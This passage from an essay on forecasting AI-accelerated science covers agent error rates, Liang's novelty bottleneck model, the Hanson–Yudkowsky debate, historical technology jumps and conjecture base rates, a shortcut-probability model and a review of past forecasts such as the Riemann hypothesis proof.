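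Software projects may be easier to divide than most research. AI Productivity cites Cotra's point that a month-long project is usually dozens of smaller tasks, many of which agents can do in parallel. A programmer can often list those tasks at the start, but a scientist may not know what to do in the second month until the first month's results are in.

### Errors that accumulate

If an agent does each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%.

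Checking along the way helps a great deal. Suppose a perfect check follows every ten steps, and the agent repeats any ten that contain an error. It will always finish, after about 111 steps on average. If it checked only at the end and started again whenever it failed, it would need about 273. Even a check that catches only nine errors out of ten raises the agent's chance of a correct final result from 37% to about 90%.

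The check has to be good at finding the agent's own mistakes, and current systems are weak at this. In the Carnegie Mellon test, the most common faults included poor self-checking and noting problems without fixing them. A proof checker such as Lean is useful because it doesn't share the model's mistakes, whereas a second copy of the model may accept an argument for the same bad reason as the first.

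Predictions about long projects also depend heavily on how errors accumulate. Suppose the agent with the 40-hour horizon has the same risk of making a fatal error in every hour. Its chance of finishing would be 50% for a 40-hour task, 6% for a 160-hour task, and less than one in a quadrillion for a 2,000-hour task. METR's curve also gives 50% at 40 hours, but it gives 23% at 160 hours and 3% at 2,000. Success can fall more slowly than a constant risk implies because agents recover from some errors and because some long tasks are easy for them. Nobody has enough data on year-long tasks to say which curve is more accurate.

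### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Even if agents do most of the work, people may have to keep telling them what to do and correcting the results. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how much of this human effort a project needs. The model divides a project into E small decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends effort on checking, correcting errors and dividing up the work, all of which grow with the project. Total human effort is therefore

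H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the effort per decision for checking, correction and division. A project with twice as many decisions needs twice as much human effort, however good the agent is. A better agent only makes the number in brackets smaller.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and each of these takes a person one unit of effort to specify. An ordinary agent needs an average of about 0.84 units of human effort per decision, more than half of it for correcting errors. A much more accurate agent that catches 80% of its own errors needs 0.36. Further improvements can't bring this below 0.3 as long as people must specify the novel decisions. These decisions limit the gains just as slow stages do in Amdahl's law. Calendar time can grow more slowly than effort, because several people can each direct their own agents. In Liang's model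 of a team, a project 100 times as large takes about 10 times as long.

Liang lists five assumptions and says what would happen if each were wrong:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, which saves a lot of effort |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | An agent can guess some of what the person wants, which lowers effort but leaves it proportional to project size |
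| Someone must inspect the output | Tests or proof checkers can take over the checking |
| People know what they want at the start | They must react to results as they arrive, which takes more effort, or the agent sets its own goals and the model no longer applies |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | The share of novel decisions falls as the project goes on |

The result would change most if agents learned during a task. If an agent needed help with its first decision, half the time with its second, a third of the time with its third, and so on, a person would have to specify only about 7 of the first 1,000 decisions and 14 of the first million. If it needed help with 30% of decisions throughout, the person would have to specify 300 and 300,000. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model to fail. Current agents learn in a limited way, since they add to their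 notes as they work but don't retrain themselves. Even if agents needed less help with decisions, the work of checking and correcting would still grow with the project unless something else reduced it.

Machine-checked verification spares people most of the checking, but Liang argues that they must still specify what they want, because finding out that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. The mathematical proofs are a strong counterexample. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved will accept any valid proof, so they only have to specify the theorem, however long the proof is, and the agent can search for the steps itself. When Claude improved the bound on the zeta function's zeros, it needed little more from a person than the task and some encouragement.

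Liang's formula follows partly from how the model defines its terms, as Liang acknowledges. If every decision takes a fixed amount of human effort on average, total effort must grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The paper's figures also suggest that improvements in reliability pay off quickly, although Liang treats them as slow to do so. An agent that is right 99% of the time per step can go 22 steps before its chance of having made no errors drops below 80%. At 99.9% it can go 223 steps. Liang assumes that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of engineering, so each equal investment would let people check about a tenth as often.

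The model is more convincing for research where people discover what they want as they go. A chemist looking for a better battery material may decide only after several failures that durability matters more than capacity, and a proof checker could not have settled that choice. An agent could make the choice alone only if it had learned, from the chemist or the results, which compromise would be worth another round of experiments.

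## Estimating the chance that one insight saves years

An AI agent that can only manage a week's work at a time could still end a ten-year programme early if it found an idea that made most of the programme unnecessary. Forecasters can't predict when such an idea will arrive the way they can predict how long a cell culture will take to grow. The best available method is to look at how often similar ideas have arrived in the past and estimate how much AI changes that rate.

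### Many small steps or a few large ones

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether progress comes mostly from small gains or large jumps. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen where computing was going more clearly than almost anyone, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made his own team radically more productive. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and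 users.

Yudkowsky replied that some insights, such as calculus, make many problems easier at once. He also pointed out that steady work can have sudden results. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. As long as each splitting atom caused slightly less than one further split on average, the reaction levelled off. With 57 layers and the control rod far enough out, the average reached 1.0006, and the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes.

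Hanson agreed that a few insights are very large. He thought the sizes of insights probably follow something like a power law, in which most are small. Suppose the number of insights above a given value falls by a factor of about 32 each time that value rises tenfold. One insight in a thousand would then be at least 100 times as valuable as the smallest, but these rare insights would supply 10% of the total value. Insights less than ten times as valuable as the smallest would supply 68%. So Hanson can be right that small steps account for most of a field's progress, while a single programme in that field still has a small chance of a very large gain.

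In a later post, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without human games and surpassed its predecessors. Hanson argued that one big advance should change the expected distribution of advances no more than one big earthquake changes the expected distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He suggested testing whether AI research is unusual by comparing its distribution of citations with those of other fields. Citations divided by the field's average follow nearly the same distribution in most fields, and he expected machine learning to look the same. He acknowledged that if citations depend on how a paper ranks within its field, and not on how large its advance is, every field will look alike even if some move in much bigger jumps.

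Small steps also don't have to be slow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because he expected no large jumps. But a field could change very quickly without large jumps if AI took thousands of small steps a day.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the small-steps view a more specific form in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one, because somebody would build a slightly worse AI before an extremely powerful one, and the worse one would already transform the economy. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with 95% of the technology may have much less than 10% of the effect. The first AlphaFold, for example, wasn't good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's structure, but AlphaFold 2 was. He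 added that neither had much effect on the wider world, because people could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy.

Christiano's best argument was that progress tends to be smoother on whatever engineers are directly trying to increase, while features that nobody is working on can change abruptly. Historical data offer a rough test of this.

### Jumps in the history of technology

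*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015; last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

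The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many were in trends so irregular that it was hard to say what to expect. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends. The researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these rates as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

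*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes what caused the ten events, and few of the causes were new scientific ideas. Some jumps happened when a technology passed a threshold. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years before 1919, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That plane crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Other jumps happened because somebody was willing to pay for something extreme. The steamship Great Eastern, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years.

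Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors are the clearest cases of new science. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. In superconductivity, the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found that a ceramic, an unexpected material, was a superconductor near that limit, and the next year a related one worked above 90 kelvin. This jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

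A great discovery may also cause no sudden jump in the outcome people care about. For example, penicillin did not suddenly put progress in reducing American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of the previous trend.

The pattern across trends gives Christiano some support. AI Impacts found large jumps in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a product's features, such as the size of ships, but none in the six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its main job. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the milestones of slow science, such as a drug that works, are more like measures of how well a product does its job than measures of its features.

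On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or 1% in a decade. That is too low to use directly, because it includes centuries when very few people did research, and because a forecaster may only want to know whether an idea will save four years. Large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of all progress in the average trend, which is the more useful figure. The rest came in smaller steps, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps.

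### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics provides another base rate. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they settled it, and updated the list in 2020. The analysis used a standard method that counts each unsolved conjecture as having lasted at least until the present. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so a conjecture had about a 0.6% chance of being settled in any given year and a 6% chance over a decade, however long it had already been open.

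People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would bias the sample toward easier ones, but hard conjectures are more likely to become famous, which has the opposite effect. The last hundred years of the curve, which cover the conjectures that stayed open longest, are also based on few data points. The 0.6% is therefore a rough guide to famous problems in the years before AI could work on them.

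### A model of the chance of a shortcut

A simple formula can combine such base rates with a guess about AI:

chance of finding a shortcut within t years = q × (1 − e^(−kht))

Here q is the chance that a shortcut exists at all. If it does, h is the yearly rate at which people would find it without AI, and k is the factor by which AI raises that rate. Suppose q is 50%, h is 2% a year and k is 5. The chance of finding a shortcut within ten years is then 32% with AI and 9% without it. Raising k further can't push the chance above 50%, because that is the chance that a shortcut exists.

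Ten years of unsuccessful AI-assisted search would lower the chance that a shortcut exists from 50% to 27%. Ten years of unsuccessful search by people alone would lower it only to 45%, because they would probably miss a shortcut even if one existed.

The main difficulty is that we can rarely estimate q and h separately from past research. A field may have found few shortcuts because few exist or because they are hard to find. These explanations can produce similar histories, but they have very different implications for AI. The table gives the chance of finding a shortcut within ten years.

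| q (a shortcut exists) | h (people's yearly rate) | Without AI | With AI, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Telling a 6% chance from a 10% chance would require data on a great many past programmes. Evidence about the problem itself helps more. A forecaster can ask whether anyone has shown that existing data contain the answer, or whether a similar problem has been solved quickly in nature or another field.

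The value of k depends on how people recognise a good idea. Suppose a laboratory can test six ideas a year and one in 300 is a shortcut, so h is 2%. An AI that suggests a thousand times as many ideas of the same quality would leave k at 1, because the laboratory would still test only six a year. If the AI could choose ideas well enough that one in 60 of those tested worked, k would be 5.

Mathematicians can check ideas much faster, and k has been far higher in their field. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release. The model produced 372 groups of related results, averaging about three hours of computing per solution. That is a success rate of about 9% if each group settled one problem. The results included solutions to 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open ones. At 0.6% a year, people would have needed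 more than 30 years to solve that many. But the model presumably solved the easiest of the 500, so another run might not bring another 30 years of progress.

A shortcut still has to be tested, which limits the time it can save. Suppose a programme would take 12 years without a shortcut, and any shortcut needs six years of tests. An insight in year 2 would end the programme in year 8, saving four years, but an insight in year 6 would save nothing. With q at 50%, h at 2% and k at 5, the chance of finding the shortcut early enough to save any time is 23%. The average saving is about nine months, including the many cases where no time is saved. If AI found every existing shortcut on the first day, the average saving would be three years.

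### A worked case in molecular modelling

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether one insight could speed up the arrival of a program that predicts drug binding as accurately as a laboratory test. A precise milestone might be a blind trial with 1,000 new molecules and 50 proteins missing from the program's training data. The program passes if its errors are no larger than the usual disagreement between two good laboratories measuring the same molecule. This standard is demanding because small errors in energy become large errors in binding strength.

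Suppose that without a shortcut, the work would take ten years of new measurements and gradual improvements to learned potentials and samplers. A shortcut would be an idea that made the same accuracy possible with existing data. Chemists would still need about two years to make the new molecules, measure them and run the blind trial, so the idea would save time only if it came within the first eight years.

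The 40% estimate for q is a judgment, because nobody can measure q. Scientists know the physics, and AlphaFold solved the related problem of protein structure, which both support a high q. But AlphaFold learned from a large, consistent archive, while binding measurements come from many laboratories that worked under different conditions, which supports a low q.

Protein folding gives a rough upper figure for h. The blind CASP tests began in 1994 and AlphaFold 2 passed them convincingly in 2020. That is one success in 26 years, or about 4% a year. A forecaster who chooses folding because it was solved will overestimate the rate. Bergal's conjectures give a lower figure of 0.6%, and 2% lies between the two.

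The best guide to k is probably Forethought's interviews with AI researchers, who expected a 2- to 20-fold speed-up from 900 times as much thought. Work on binding resembles theirs because much of it is training and testing models on computers. But the interviews were about faster progress in general, not finding one particular idea, so the figure of 5 is also partly a judgment.

With these inputs, the chance of a shortcut that saves time is 22%, compared with 6% without AI. The average saving is about one year. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

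| Input | Main value | Basis | Values tried | Chance of saving time | Average years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 40% | Judgment | 20% to 70% | 11% to 39% | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| h | 2% a year | Between conjectures and protein folding | 0.6% to 4% | 9% to 32% | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| k | 5 | Forethought's interviews | 2 to 20 | 11% to 38% | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Final tests | 2 years | Judgment | 4 years to 1 year | 18% to 24% | 0.6 to 1.2 |
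| Programme without a shortcut | 10 years | Judgment | 5 to 15 years | 10% to 29% | 0.2 to 2.3 |

The time a shortcut saves depends as much on the length of the ordinary programme as on the shortcut itself. If AI also speeds up the small steps, so that chemists would reach the goal in five years anyway, a shortcut would save only about two months on average. Someone who agrees with Hanson about small steps could therefore expect the same early date as someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about large insights, though for a different reason.

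The chance is about 1% with the first four inputs at their least favourable values and 70% with them at their most favourable, so the 22% is only a starting point. Its main use is in helping two forecasters find which input they disagree about and revise their estimates as time passes. For example, if four years of serious AI-assisted work produced no shortcut, q should fall from 40% to 31%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

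Inputs like these rely on judgment, so it helps to know how accurate people's past judgments about AI and science have been. The best records concern mathematics, where it is relatively easy to tell whether a prediction has come true.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which they disagreed, and chose whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his own estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. Christiano had written in advance that this would raise his estimate of a sudden AI takeoff from 30% to 50%, which made the result harder to dismiss. The outcome favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, but both had thought it unlikely, and Christiano warned that the bet had little to do with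 whether progress comes in jumps.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its expert panel, LEAP, how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar answers. About 14 months later, AI and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

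Many of the experts with low forecasts argued from a base rate, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is about 0.65% per problem per year, very close to the rate in Bergal's data. At that rate, there was an 18% chance that at least one of the six remaining problems would be solved within five years. The median forecast of 20% by 2030 was therefore about what one would expect if mathematicians kept their old pace and AI had some part in whatever they solved. In the model's terms, the experts had set k close to 1. Counting only the Riemann hypothesis, the six problems have since been solved at about 20 times the old rate. An estimate based on one or two solutions is very uncertain, but this one is hard to reconcile with a k of 1.

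Other experts thought AI could not supply the necessary "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its partners were close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved a version of Navier–Stokes 20 months after that January statement. The head of DeepMind had an interest in sounding confident, but he was much closer to the truth than the Clay president, probably because he knew what the latest systems could do.

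The forecasting website Metaculus has a more mixed record. Its question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* covered the period before July 2025. Users gave a probability of 0.8%, and no AI solved one. Their forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much too late. Thezvi notes that it was in the 2040s as late as July 2026, though many users don't return to update their forecasts, so current opinion may have been less far off. Claude did no better, giving a chance of 0.05% when asked about a 40-day period that included the proof and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

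| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | Below 8% (Christiano), above 16% (Yudkowsky) | Yes, July 2025 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 0.8% (Metaculus) | No |
| AI solves or substantially helps with one by 2027 | 10% (LEAP experts) | Yes in substance, November 2026 |
| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s (Metaculus, July 2026) | November 2026 |
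| An AI working independently solves a Millennium problem and a journal publishes it | 26.5% before 2030 (Metaculus) | Open |

Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so no single row shows bad judgment. The misses all depended on how quickly AI improved at mathematics, so they are closer to one large error than to several independent ones.

The last question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), could resolve long after AI makes the breakthrough, which is a separate source of error. A mathematician guided the Riemann proof, so it probably doesn't qualify, and a journal may take years to publish any proof. The 17 people who had answered by June 2026 could therefore be right about the question even if they were badly wrong about AI. Some LEAP experts gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least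 two years of scrutiny. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, since it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. Forecasters should therefore estimate separate dates for a discovery and its official recognition.

Forecasters can also overreact to surprises. After the Riemann proof, the betting-market probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Thezvi thinks the old probability was too low and the new one an overreaction. In the model's terms, the proof was good evidence for a higher k in mathematics, but weaker evidence that current ideas are enough to settle P versus NP.

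Accurate predictions can also mislead when people notice them only afterwards. In July 2026 a writer known as Myk posted a story in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November, the same day that Lean experts confirmed the real proof. In the same story, AI overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. With enough people posting dates, somebody was likely to come close.

It isn't clear whom to trust instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Opinion has also moved slowly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from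 38% in the first survey to 53% in the eighth.

Fewer forecasts about laboratory science have reached their target dates, and overconfidence has been more common there. Structural biologists in the 1990s thought they had largely solved protein folding, and Amodei conceded in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of progress a year. The LEAP experts were cautious about drugs, expecting AI-discovered products to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters agreed with them about 2027 and 2030 but expected 45% in 2040.

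The surprises in mathematics are not a good reason to raise the figure for 2030. On the usual schedule, a molecule that AI discovers in December 2026 would go through a year of animal tests, six years of human trials and a year of review, and reach the market around the end of 2034. Sales in 2030 will depend almost entirely on drugs that companies are already testing, and on which of those drugs count as AI-discovered.
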